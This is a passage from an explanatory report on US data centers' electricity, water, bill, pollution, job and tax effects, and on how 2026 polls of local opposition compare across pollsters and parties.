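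The worry about water is well founded where a data center uses evaporative cooling and the local system has little water to spare, but mostly unfounded where the center uses dry cooling or the town has plenty of water.

### How much electricity do data centers use?

US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that this will reach 649 TWh, or 11.8%, in 2030, with a full range of 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5 to 15.3%.

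The researchers, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, did not add up the projects that companies have announced. They used sales data to estimate how many computers would be running, multiplied that by the power each one draws, and added the electricity for cooling and other equipment. The result depends heavily on a few uncertain assumptions:

- If AI computers that respond to users are busier than expected and draw more power while idle, the total for 2030 rises to 782 TWh.
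- If companies install 15% fewer AI chips than expected, it falls to 578 TWh.
- If AI chips last four years instead of five, it falls to 590 TWh.

Recent forecasts of chip sales in 2030 are up to 50% lower than earlier ones, partly because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips. In early 2025, the International Energy Agency projected that U.S. data centers would use only about 430 TWh of electricity in 2030. Even that would be more than double their 2024 use, so there is little doubt that their electricity use will rise.

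In the laboratory's main forecast, data centers account for a third of the growth in electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, and other uses account for the rest.

A single campus can draw hundreds of megawatts. At a steady 300 megawatts, it would use 2.6 TWh a year. That is less than 0.1% of US electricity, but as much as about 250,000 average homes use, which could easily be more homes than the surrounding county has. Announced sizes can exaggerate actual use, because data centers draw on average only about half of the grid capacity they request.

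Whether the grid can supply this much power depends on the region. PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, and Washington, D.C. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study by New Jersey's utility regulator, reports that PJM expects its summer peak to rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030, largely because of data centers. New power plants are not opening fast enough. PJM fell 210 megawatts short of its target for the year beginning in June 2026 and about 6,520 megawatts short for the following year (Utility Dive, 2026). The target includes a reserve for emergencies, so a shortfall makes blackouts more likely but not certain.

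Dry cooling can worsen the problem because it needs the most extra electricity on hot afternoons, when air conditioners are also running. A town short of water may therefore want a data center to use dry cooling, while a region short of power may want the same data center to cool with water.

Large data centers use a lot of electricity wherever they are, but the worry that they won't leave enough for everyone else is justified only in some regions, most clearly in PJM's.

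### Do data centers raise electricity bills?

A data center can push other customers' bills up or down. Much of a utility's spending goes to power lines, substations and plants, which cost about the same however much electricity flows through them. A large new customer can lower bills by letting the utility spread those fixed costs over more sales, but it can also raise them if the utility has to build more.

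A hypothetical utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour toward those costs. A new data center then begins using 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 230 megawatts.

| New fixed costs to serve the data center | Fixed costs per kWh, if all customers share them equally |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3 cents |
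| $200 million a year | 10.0 cents |
| $400 million a year | 11.7 cents |

A data center's effect on rates depends on how much new equipment it needs and how state regulators divide the cost. If the utility has spare capacity, everyone's rate falls. If it must spend $400 million a year on new equipment, everyone's rate rises unless regulators make the data center pay more than an equal share. If they charge it the full $400 million, other customers keep paying 10 cents.

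Until recently, growth in electricity demand tended to go with lower prices. The American Public Power Association reports a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory analysis which found that, between 2019 and 2024, prices fell after inflation in the states where electricity use grew the most and generally rose in states where it shrank. The laboratory's peer-reviewed article on the subject is Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*.

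However, cheap electricity may have attracted the new customers, in which case growth did not cause the low prices. EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, tried to correct for companies' choice of location and still found that data centers modestly lowered average rates between 2015 and 2024 (EPRI 2026). Its funders benefit from higher sales, so researchers without that interest need to confirm the result.

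A lower average electricity price in a state does not prove that families there paid less, because large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households do. If a data center paying 9 cents joins a utility whose other customers pay 15, the average falls even though no household's rate has changed.

Evidence from PJM, however, suggests that a data center can raise its neighbors' costs even if it pays in full for its own share. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year, and it buys enough capacity to cover the peak demand it expects, plus a reserve. All the plants it chooses generally receive the same price, set by the most expensive one it needs. When expected demand rises faster than companies can build plants, that price rises for all the capacity PJM buys.

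Monitoring Analytics (2026), the independent monitor of PJM's market, found that the total cost of wholesale power was 50.3% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The monitor's percentages imply the following costs per megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours).

| Part of the wholesale cost | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49 | $73 | $23 |
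| Capacity | $6 | $20 | $13 |
| Transmission | $19 | $20 | $1 |
| **Total, including other costs** | **$76** | **$115** | **$38** |

Capacity costs tripled, but energy costs account for about three-fifths of the total increase. The monitor attributes $10.48 per megawatt-hour of the capacity cost to current and expected data centers, according to Utility Dive. That is more than half of the capacity cost and 9% of the total wholesale cost. It equals about one cent per kilowatt-hour, so a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more a month if its utility passed on the full amount.

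The true effect could be larger, because the monitor's figure leaves out any influence data centers had on energy prices or transmission costs. It could also be smaller, because some utilities own their plants or have long-term contracts, so their customers do not pay the full auction price. BTW Media reports that PJM cautioned against treating auction totals as the final cost to customers.

Much of the extra cost is for data centers that don't exist yet. In PJM's December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion total to data centers, including about $6.2 billion to centers not yet built, Utility Dive reported. If some of them never open, customers will have paid for capacity they did not need. Across the last four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion to data centers, or 46% of the total.

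The studies of past prices are consistent with the figures from PJM because the studies stop in 2024, before PJM's capacity costs jumped. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) notes that additional supply was relatively cheap in the years when growth coincided with lower prices, and warns that recent trends in PJM may break the pattern. Wiser (2025) writes in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* that the outlook "could go either way."

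Data centers can affect water bills in the same way. Newton County expected water rates to rise by 33% over two years, compared with the usual 2% or so a year, unless it found outside funding for the upgrades it needed to serve industrial users and other growth. In Leesburg, Virginia, a technology company agreed to pay $25 million for water and sewer improvements so that residents would not have to. The Dalles expects its rates to rise by 7% by 2036 as it makes $260 million of improvements, and revenue from Google should cover nearly a quarter of the cost.

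The worry about bills is justified for many customers in PJM's region, where one in five Americans lives. Elsewhere, the record up to 2024 gives little support for it as a general rule. That record is a poor guide to the next few years in places where demand is now growing faster than supply.

### What did the technology companies promise?

Seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They promised to supply their own power, pay for grid upgrades, negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment whether they use it or not, according to PolicyRisk's *Big Tech Pledges* (2026).

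That last promise addresses a real risk. Without it, if a utility builds a $500 million line for a data center that closes after five years, the remaining customers could have to pay off the rest of its cost.

The pledge is not binding and sets no penalty for companies that break it. State regulators and utilities still decide what each customer pays. According to a news summary carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists, the pledge was unlikely to lower bills soon. In *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026), energy market experts said it would not shield ordinary customers from the costs.

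Even if every company keeps its promise, a data center can often start operating before a new power plant can, and in the meantime it competes with everyone else for existing supply. The pledge covers only seven companies, and many other firms build data centers. It also does not undo the results of auctions that PJM has already held. The market monitor's figures show that data centers were raising electricity prices in PJM's region, although President Trump said at the signing that data centers were not raising prices.

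Monitoring Analytics has proposed a stricter rule for PJM that would require new data centers to secure new generation through 15-year contracts. Utilities serving centers without such contracts would have to buy capacity for them in a separate auction, which would help keep other customers from paying the added cost.

### Air pollution, noise and wastewater

A data center that generates its own electricity can pollute the air nearby, while one that uses the grid causes air pollution mainly at power plants, which may be far away. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites a study by the research firm Cleanview, which found that a third of planned data centers would have their own power supply, mostly from natural gas. Companies often choose this when the local grid can't deliver enough power soon enough.

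Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. How much they emit depends on the turbine model and its pollution controls. A turbine that is a data center's main source of power runs day and night, so its emissions add up over the year even if the hourly rate is low.

Backup generators usually burn diesel, which produces soot as well as nitrogen oxides, but operators run them mainly for tests and during power cuts. A large campus may have dozens, and if they all start at once, the air nearby can be bad for several hours even though their annual emissions are small. Annual averages for water use can hide the worst days in the same way.

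Data center noise comes mostly from fans, cooling equipment and generators. Doubling the number of identical fans adds about 3 decibels, a barely noticeable change. Moving twice as far from a small source in open country reduces the noise by about 6 decibels, so a house 400 meters away would receive about 12 decibels less than one at 100 meters, which most people would hear as less than half as loud. Noise from a long row of fans fades more slowly with distance. The steadiness of the sound can be as annoying as its volume, especially at night in a quiet rural area.

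Some solutions to one worry could make another worse. Dry coolers save water but rely on fans, which use electricity and make noise. A company that builds its own gas plant to protect other customers' bills may bring the emissions closer to those customers' homes.

Data centers also discharge wastewater, which matters to people worried about groundwater contamination. Water drained from cooling towers contains concentrated minerals and may contain treatment chemicals. The Congressional Research Service says that most centers send it to public treatment plants, and that operators may need federal permits to discharge it elsewhere. Sediment and runoff from construction can also affect nearby streams.

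A permit shows how much pollution a site is allowed to emit, which can be much more than it does emit. To find out what residents breathe and hear, an inspector would have to take readings at the nearest homes before and after a center opens, including on days when the backup generators run. Readings from one site would also be little help in judging another with different equipment.

Noise and exhaust fade with distance, so a data center can be a serious nuisance to the nearest homes but imperceptible a few miles away. Pew found that people within 5 miles of a data center held about the same views as everyone else, which may be partly because few of them would live close enough to hear it.

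The facts support the worry about pollution only in some places, mainly near data centers that run their own turbines, test many diesel generators or have large banks of fans close to homes.

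## Why do supporters say they are in favor, and do the jobs and tax revenue follow?

Most supporters of a local data center hoped it would bring jobs. Building a large one employs thousands of people, but running it takes only a few hundred. Few supporters mentioned tax revenue. It can be substantial, as in Loudoun County, Virginia, but some states give up part of it to attract developers. Despite these benefits, the share of Virginia voters who would be comfortable with a new data center in their community fell by about half between 2023 and 2026.

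### What supporters wrote

In the April survey, two-thirds of supporters gave an economic reason, and most of those mentioned jobs.

| Reason | Share of supporters | Margin of error | Approximate share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economic benefits, total** | about 67% | ±5 points | 18% |
| Jobs | 55% | ±5 points | 15% |
| Tax revenue | 13% | ±4 points | 3-4% |

Others mentioned housing and infrastructure or general economic benefits. Jones adds that smaller shares looked forward to what AI could do for technology or for themselves. The margins of error are based on an assumed total of about 550 supporters, of whom only about 70 cited tax revenue. The gap between jobs and tax revenue is far too large to be due to chance.

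Supporters agreed on their reasons more than opponents did. More than half gave the same specific reason, while no more than 18% of opponents mentioned water and no more than 18% mentioned energy. In the University of Virginia's June survey, the words supporters used most were "jobs," "community" and "future." Yet close to 80% of them said all five factors on the researchers' list had influenced them, including effects on the environment and local resources. Supporters who wrote only "jobs" had probably thought about water too and decided the jobs were worth it.

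Some opponents also cite jobs, because they fear that AI will replace workers. Someone can expect a data center to employ people in her town and still expect the AI it runs to put people out of work elsewhere. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* reports that the share of Americans who thought AI would harm employment was 46 percentage points larger than the share who thought it would help.

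The figure for tax revenue may be low partly because the question was open-ended. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) describes a May survey that asked 1,000 people what would be on their minds if a company proposed a data center nearby. Jobs and tax revenue drew similar shares, 27.1% and 26.7%, far below higher energy or water prices (58.8%) and harm to the environment (50.4%). If Verasight gave people a list of answers to choose from, they may have picked tax revenue because they saw it there, even though few would have thought of it unprompted.

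### Who supports data centers?

In the March survey, 27% of adults favored a local data center, and support was highest among Republicans. Support was similar in a June poll that asked a different question. Potomac Local News' *Poll* (2026) reports that 24% of voters said local governments should encourage data centers because they create jobs and tax revenue and support the digital economy, while 62% preferred caution. The question combined three benefits, so the result can't show which one mattered most.

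Support was 11 points higher among men than women in Gallup's March survey. The Rainey Center, a policy organization that tests messages about data centers on voters, found a wider gap in favorable views, with 39% of men and 20% of women holding them.

The role of education is less clear. In the Rainey Center's poll, 36% of college graduates and 24% of other voters had a favorable view. But Gallup found almost no difference in total opposition by education, and *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) found no correlation between education and support. One possible explanation is that graduates think better of data centers in general but are no more willing to live near one.

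Clark and Halsey also found more support among people who use AI, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that using AI did not predict whether a person would later oppose a data center. These findings could both be right if people who use AI started out more supportive and were then just as affected by whatever turned opinion against data centers in 2026.

The column *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers* predicts that support will grow with time. It appeared on FXBG Advance, a news site partly funded by a data center company. The column reports that people aged 35 to 49 are generally the most supportive, and predicts that support among those over 50 will rise as this group ages. That would require people to keep their opinions for decades, but opinion on data centers has recently shifted within months. Gallup also found nothing unusual about middle-aged people's views.

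### How many jobs does a data center bring?

A data center needs many workers while it is being built and few afterwards. Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, is a large example. ConstructConnect's *Gallup Survey Finds Local Opposition to Data Centers as U.S. Construction Surges* (2026) gives the company's own forecast:

| Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana | |
|---|---|
| Cost | $10 billion |
| Land | 1,500 acres |
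| Power | 1 gigawatt |
| Construction jobs at the peak | more than 4,000 |
| Permanent jobs | about 300 |

At its peak, construction would employ at least 13 workers for every permanent employee. The finished campus would provide one job for every five acres, or for every $33 million spent.

The construction jobs are temporary, so they can't permanently replace the jobs a town lost when a factory closed, but they still matter. If the site employs an average of 2,500 people for three years, they would do 7,500 years' work, as much as the 300 permanent employees would do in 25 years. An electrician who lives nearby would benefit from three years of steady work. But contractors on a project this size may have to bring in many workers from elsewhere, who leave when it ends.

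Many people seem to expect data centers to create lasting jobs, including nearly two-thirds of respondents in the Harvard and MIT poll. They were right that a data center would create some, but the poll did not measure how many they expected. Gallup's jobs category combines construction work and permanent jobs, so it can't show which kind supporters had in mind.

Data centers also support local employment beyond the 300 permanent jobs. They hire outside firms for repairs and security, their employees spend money in local shops, and a county can use the tax revenue to hire teachers. An estimate that includes all of this can be several times the number of people who work on the site. It can also be too high if some of the people it counts would have found other work anyway.

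An economist could measure the full effect on employment by comparing counties that gained a data center with similar counties that did not, from before construction until several years after opening. Similar counties are hard to find because developers choose places with plenty of land and power, which may be growing for other reasons. The study would also need to report construction and permanent jobs separately, because data that ended during construction could make the benefit look many times larger than it would be five years later.

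### Does the tax revenue follow?

The case for tax revenue is stronger than the case for jobs. A data center pays property tax on expensive buildings and, in some states, on the computers inside them. It also costs a county little in services because, unlike new housing, it doesn't add children to the schools.

Loudoun County, part of a cluster of hundreds of data centers outside Washington, D.C., called "Data Center Alley," is probably the best example. The county has lowered property taxes by 30% over the past decade, according to Halper, Clement and colleagues in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against them*. Local leaders in Virginia credit data centers with helping to keep property taxes down and schools well funded. *Americans oppose AI data centres more than any building* (Stan, 2026) also describes the centers as quietly funding the state's schools.

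Few counties can expect to do as well, because few will ever have so many data centers. Computers also lose value quickly, so where a county taxes them, the revenue lasts only if the owner keeps replacing them.

Even in Loudoun, many residents do not believe they benefit. In a poll by The Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School, 51% of the county's voters said data centers were making their tax bills worse, and only 25% said the effect on property tax rates was positive. The pollsters interviewed just 160 people there, so each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, but the gap is too wide to be chance. Terry Clower, a professor at the Schar School, called the result surprising and said anyone in Loudoun who sees no benefit "should look at their tax bill."

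Rising home values might explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a homeowner pays a 1% property tax on a $500,000 house, or $5,000 a year. Over ten years the county cuts the rate to 0.7%, but the house rises in value to $800,000, so her bill goes up to $5,600. At the old rate she would owe $8,000, so the cut saves her $2,400 a year, but she sees only that her bill has gone up by $600.

State tax exemptions can reduce the revenue from data centers. Virginia, for example, exempts them from sales tax if they meet investment requirements. Such exemptions can be very large because equipment can make up most of a data center's cost. ConstructConnect reports a $1.4 billion exemption package for a proposed $19.5 billion data center in Genesee County, New York. Even if the data center had 1,000 permanent employees, more than three times as many as Meta expects in Lebanon, the exemption would amount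 to $1.4 million per job.

New York loses that $1.4 billion only if the developer would have built there without the exemption. If the developer would otherwise have gone to another state, New York would never have collected the tax. For example, suppose a state exempts ten data centers that would each have owed $100 million.

| Data centers that came because of the exemption | Tax lost on the others | Tax lost per data center attracted |
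|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | $800 million | $400 million |
| 5 of 10 | $500 million | $100 million |
| 8 of 10 | $200 million | $25 million |

Whether the exemption is worth its cost depends on how many companies it persuades to come. That number is hard to find out, because every company has a reason to say it would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, raised this problem when she resisted calls to cut the tax breaks, asking, "How many fewer data centers might come to Virginia?" She also asked how much local revenue the state might then have to replace. A county can gain from a data center while the state pays much of the cost of attracting it, because the property tax and the exemption affect different budgets.

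In a Scioto Analysis survey of 14 economists, ten disagreed that tax incentives for data centers are an efficient way to stimulate job growth in Ohio, three were uncertain and one agreed. Eight also disagreed that the economic benefits of new data centers outweigh their costs to the environment and the energy market. These are the opinions of a small panel rather than measured effects. The first question was only about jobs, and an incentive that creates few jobs could still pay for itself through property taxes.

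### Do benefits win people over?

Virginia is a useful case because its residents have more experience with data centers than almost anyone. The Post and the Schar School asked voters there the same questions in 2023 and in late March 2026. The 2026 survey included 1,101 people and had a margin of error of ±3.4 points.

| Virginia voters | 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with a new data center in their community | 69% | 35% | −34 points |
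| Democrats comfortable with one | 72% | 28% | −44 points |
| Favor tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs | 61% | 37% | −24 points |

All three changes are much too large to be due to sampling error. In a separate question, 67% wanted to end the state's sales-tax exemption and 26% wanted to keep it.

In 2026, 56% of Virginia voters still said data centers had a positive effect on job growth, and more voters thought the effect on the local economy was positive than negative. Only 35% were comfortable with a new data center, so at least 21% believed data centers helped job growth but were not comfortable with a new one. The drawbacks evidently mattered more to them. Of all voters, 57% said data centers were having a negative effect on home energy bills, and 59% said the same about the local environment.

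The poll also suggests that the party divide in Virginia is recent. In 2023, Democrats were about as likely as the average voter to be comfortable with data centers. By 2026, they were 7 points less likely. If about a third of the voters were Democrats, roughly 38% of the other voters were comfortable, 10 points more than among Democrats. That gap is close to the 12-point party gap in total opposition that Gallup found nationally the same month.

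Zhang and Siddiki write in *Data centers' neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that people in northern Virginia have lived with data centers for many years but are resisting new ones. In Prince William County, officials gave up on a 1,700-acre campus that could have held 37 data centers next to a Civil War battlefield.

Polls are more favorable to developers when they tell respondents about the benefits of data centers. *Polling shows American voters divided but open to data center growth* (Knowles, 2026) reports that jobs and local investment can build support. When the Rainey Center told voters about possible community benefits, such as local jobs, community funds and better infrastructure, the share who became more supportive was 28 points larger than the share who became less supportive. Telling voters about electric grid upgrades worked even better, with 42% becoming more supportive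 and about 9% less supportive. Arguments about taxes and jobs also worked better than arguments about competing with China. In an Echelon Insights poll described by FXBG Advance, support rarely fell below 50% when the developer made commitments on bills, water, job training and taxes.

These results probably overstate how many people would change their minds because of the benefits. A person who already supports data centers can truthfully say that a promise of jobs makes her more supportive, and an opponent can become slightly less hostile but remain an opponent. Respondents also heard about the benefits without a neighbor or local campaigner there to dispute them.

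Plautz and Marshall report that in POLITICO's January poll, opposition rose to almost 60% when the question included a hypothetical $50 cost increase. Christopher Borick, a political scientist at Muhlenberg College, said that support is fragile if it drops so fast when people hear of a cost.

In June, the University of Virginia asked how large a one-time tax rebate for all residents would have to be for people to support a local data center. Among the 2,642 people who opposed one or had no opinion, the median answer was $10,000.

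Taken at face value, the results suggest that a $10,000 rebate would win over half of the non-supporters and raise support from less than 20% to nearly 60%. The researchers put the cost at $240 million for a median-sized county, which implies about 24,000 residents. The $240 million is twice what Meta plans to spend on water and other public infrastructure in Lebanon, but only 2.4% of the cost of the campus. If a data center paid such a county $20 million a year in taxes, it would take 12 years to reach $10,000 per resident.

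People may respond differently to a real offer than to a survey question. Some may name a high price because they expect to bargain, and others who say they would take $10,000 might refuse it from a company they distrust. Some would probably refuse any realistic offer. Of the non-supporters, 22% said they would accept only a payment of more than $1 million. They make up about 18% of everyone surveyed, roughly the same share as those who supported a data center without being paid.

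## Do other polls find the same divides, and have they changed since March 2026?

Later polls in 2026 also found Democrats 15 to 25 points more opposed than Republicans to a local data center. Opposition grew in both parties during the year, and in POLITICO's polls it grew much faster among Democrats. The overall level of opposition is harder to determine, because two pollsters can report very different figures for the same weeks.

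### Why did Annenberg find 49% when Gallup found 71%?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from February 17 to March 20, a period that covers all of Gallup's interviews. It found that 49% opposed new data centers in their area, 22 points lower than Gallup's figure. Sampling error could explain a difference of only about 5 points.

Most of the difference probably comes from the answers on offer. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and about 30% did. Gallup offered no neutral answer, and only 3% had no opinion. Among people who took a side, the two polls nearly agree:

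Annenberg: 49 / (49 + 21) = 70% opposed

Gallup: 71 / (71 + 27) = 72% opposed

If Annenberg had pressed its neutral respondents to choose, leaving only 3% of the sample without an opinion, and they had divided like everyone else, total opposition would have been about 68%. They might have divided differently, since people without a firm view can differ from people who have one. To match Gallup exactly, about four in five of the neutral respondents who chose a side would have had to choose opposition.

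By that estimate, only about 3 points remain to be explained by other differences between the surveys, which is less than the sampling error. Gallup mentioned AI in its question, interviewed people by telephone and had already asked them about environmental problems. Any of these could have had a larger effect only if something else partly offset it.

The mention of AI probably made little difference to the answers. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,702 registered voters on April 3-7 that compared two versions of a question. One version described data centers as powering technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)", and the other described them only as storing information and processing data. Opposition to building them across the country was 55% with the mention of AI and 51% without it. Opposition to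 building them in the respondent's local area was about 65% in both versions. If half the respondents saw each version, the margin of error for the comparison is about 5 points, so the survey could have missed a small effect.

This result seems to conflict with ITIF's August poll, in which opposition was 9 points higher for data centers that train AI than for those that handle banking and streaming. But ITIF named familiar uses for the second kind, while by April many voters who read "data center" without explanation may already have been thinking of AI.

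The effect of polling by telephone is harder to separate from the effect of offering a neutral answer. People answering on a screen can select "neither" from the list with one click, while people on the phone hear four choices and have to volunteer that none of them fits.

A June survey by the University of Virginia provides indirect evidence that Gallup's high figure for opposition doesn't depend on asking about pollution first. The survey was about data centers rather than a long list of environmental problems, and its question was almost the same as Gallup's. About 65% of respondents were opposed, fewer than one in five were in favor, and the rest chose "no opinion," which Gallup had not offered. Among people who took a side, about 78% were opposed, more than in Gallup's poll. However, opinion may also have shifted in the three months between the surveys.

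The drop from 71% opposed in Gallup's poll to 65% in the University of Virginia's June survey is therefore not evidence that opposition softened. Strong opposition was similar in the two polls, at 48% and 45%, as expected if the people who choose "no opinion" mostly have weak views.

### How much do pollsters disagree?

Leaving out neutral answers also brings several later polls closer together. Volcovici and Lange report that in a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% would oppose a data center in their community and 14% were fine with one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports that in an October CNBC poll, 63% of voters opposed an AI data center within 10 miles of home and 13% favored one. Among those who took a side, opposition was 80% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 83% in the CNBC poll.

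Other polls still differ widely. Plautz and Marshall report that more people supported than opposed a data center within three miles of home in POLITICO's January poll. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI laboratories, found a similar result in June, according to the radio station KFGO. The table also includes an Economist/YouGov poll from Draeger's (2026) *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* and a survey of likely voters from Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

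| Poll in 2026 | Site | Who answered | Opposed | In favor | Neither or unsure | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO, January | Within 3 miles | Adults | 28% | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| Annenberg, Feb.-March | Your area | Adult citizens | 49% | 21% | 30% | 70% |
| Gallup, March | Your area | Adults | 71% | 27% | 3% | 72% |
| Change Research, April | Local area | Registered voters | 65% | 25-26% | 10% | 72% |
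| Economist/YouGov, by mid-June | Community | Americans | 60% | 24% | 16% | 71% |
| University of Virginia, June | Local area | Adults | 65% | about 18% | about 17% | about 78% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June | Community | Americans | 57% | 14% | 29% | 80% |
| Milltown Partners, June | Near home | Americans | 34% | 38% | 28% | 47% |
| Annenberg, June-July | Your area | Adult citizens | 61% | 14% | 25% | 81% |
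| POLITICO, July | Within 3 miles | Adults | 41% | 24% | 35% | 63% |
| CNBC, October | Within 10 miles | Voters | 63% | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Rasmussen, November | Community | Likely voters | 57% | 35% | 8% | 62% |

The three-mile distance in POLITICO's question can't explain why its figures are so low. It should have produced more opposition than Gallup's "your area," because opposition usually rises when a question names a nearby site. In Change Research's April survey, a little over half of voters opposed building data centers in the country, 65% opposed it in their local area and nearly three-quarters opposed it near their own home. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports the same pattern in a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, with 40% opposed nationally, 52% in the state and 65% in their own town.

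Online polling can't explain the difference either. Change Research also polls online, and in December 2025, about five weeks before POLITICO's first poll, it found 64% of voters opposed to construction near their homes and 23% in favor. Opposition was 36 points higher than in POLITICO's poll.

Public First conducted POLITICO's January and July polls as well as the ITIF poll, which found 46% opposed in August. All three found less opposition than most other pollsters did around the same time. Survey researchers call a consistent difference of this kind a house effect. It can come from how a firm recruits people, how it weights them or what it asks beforehand, and the published figures don't show which is responsible here.

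Rasmussen's finding that 57% of all its respondents were opposed is also puzzling, because the CBS News exit poll two weeks earlier found 62% opposition among Republicans alone. Even if Rasmussen's likely voters included more Republicans than other samples, that would not seem to explain the lower figure.

In POLITICO's January poll, 53% of people who said they lived within a mile of a data center would support another, compared with 31% of those 20 miles or more away. Pew, with a far larger sample and a database of real locations, found almost no difference by distance in people's views of data centers' effects. Many of POLITICO's respondents were unsure or mistaken about what a data center is, so they may also have been wrong about how far away the nearest one was. In Milltown's poll, only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home, so the lack of a nearby one doesn't prevent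 opposition.

### Is the party gap similar in other polls?

Every poll with party figures found Democrats more opposed than Republicans.

| Poll in 2026 | Site | Who answered | Democrats opposed | Republicans opposed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | Your area | Adults | 75% | 63% | 12 points |
| Change Research, April | Local area | Registered voters | 73-76% | 53-55% | about 20 points |
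| Reuters/Ipsos, June | Community | Americans | about 67% | about 50% | about 17 points |
| Annenberg, June-July | Your area | Adult citizens | 69% | 54% | 15 points |
| POLITICO, July | Within 3 miles | Harris and Trump voters | 53% | 33% | 20 points |
| CBS News exit poll, November | Community | Midterm voters | 87% | 62% | 25 points |

Gallup's gap is the smallest, but its margin of error is nearly 10 points, so the true gap in March could have been as large as 22 points. Gallup's result is therefore consistent with every other poll in the table except the exit poll. Some of the difference may also come from who answered, because voters tend to be more partisan than nonvoters. A survey of voters can find a wider gap than a survey of all adults even if each person would answer both surveys the same way.

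CNBC's October poll also found more support among Republicans than Democrats. Among Democrats, 80% opposed a nearby center and 4% supported one, while 24% of Republicans and people who lean Republican supported one. The 20-point gap in support is wider than the 11-point gap Gallup found in March. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were again somewhat more favorable than other Republicans, but more of them opposed a nearby center (40%) than supported one (29%).

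In Gallup's poll, independents were almost as opposed as Democrats, but Annenberg's summer survey found 53% of independents opposed, about the same as Republicans. The two pollsters define independents differently. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) lists only 115 independents in its spring sample, along with 646 Democrats and 519 Republicans, so Annenberg evidently counts most independents who lean toward a party as members of that party. Gallup counts these leaners as independents. A group of 115 also has a margin of error of about 12 points, so Annenberg's figure is weak evidence either way.

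Two other polls, from August and September, are useful for describing national opinion but not the party gap. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports an August 28-31 survey in which 51% called new data centers bad for the country and 20% called them good. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) covers a September AP-NORC poll that measured concern about AI's environmental impact rather than opposition to a nearby data center.

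### How fast did opposition grow?

Pollsters differ in their questions and methods, and the resulting differences in their results, called house effects, make it unsafe to compare one pollster's January figure with another's July figure. Comparing figures from the same pollster avoids most of that problem, since the question and method stay roughly the same.

| Series | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
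| Annenberg, your area | 49% (Feb.-March 2026) | 61% (June-July 2026) |
| POLITICO, within 3 miles | 28% (January 2026) | 41% (July), 50% (October) |
| Change Research, local area | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
| Rasmussen, community | 52% (July 2026) | 57% (November 2026) |

All four figures rose. The 12-point increase in Annenberg's survey is more than twice its margin of error, and POLITICO's 22-point increase is too large to be due to chance. Rasmussen's 5-point increase barely exceeds its margin of error of about 4 points. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) also reports a series by Heatmap Pro, a research service, that found a 33-point swing in the year to August.

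Change Research's figures suggest that much of the shift came before Gallup's poll. Between March and December 2025, local opposition doubled and support fell from a slim majority to 36%. Gallup therefore recorded its 71% partway through a rapid change, and the party gap may have been changing as well.

The new opponents included both former supporters and people who had been neutral. In Annenberg's survey, support fell by 7 points and the neutral share fell by about 5. Those are net figures, so more people than that may have changed their minds.

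### Has the party gap widened?

POLITICO's polls are the best evidence that the partisan divide has changed. The January and July figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026) and BTW Media. The polls group people by their 2024 presidential vote, which leaves out everyone who didn't vote.

| A data center within 3 miles | January | July | Change |
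|---|---|---|---|
| Harris voters opposed | 33% | 53% | +20 points |
| Trump voters opposed | 26% | 33% | +7 points |
| **Gap in opposition** | 7 points | 20 points | +13 points |
| Harris voters in favor | 36% | 22% | −14 points |
| Trump voters in favor | 45% | 34% | −11 points |
| **Gap in support** | 9 points | 12 points | +3 points |

(The Washington Examiner gives the rise among Trump voters as 8 points, presumably from unrounded figures.)

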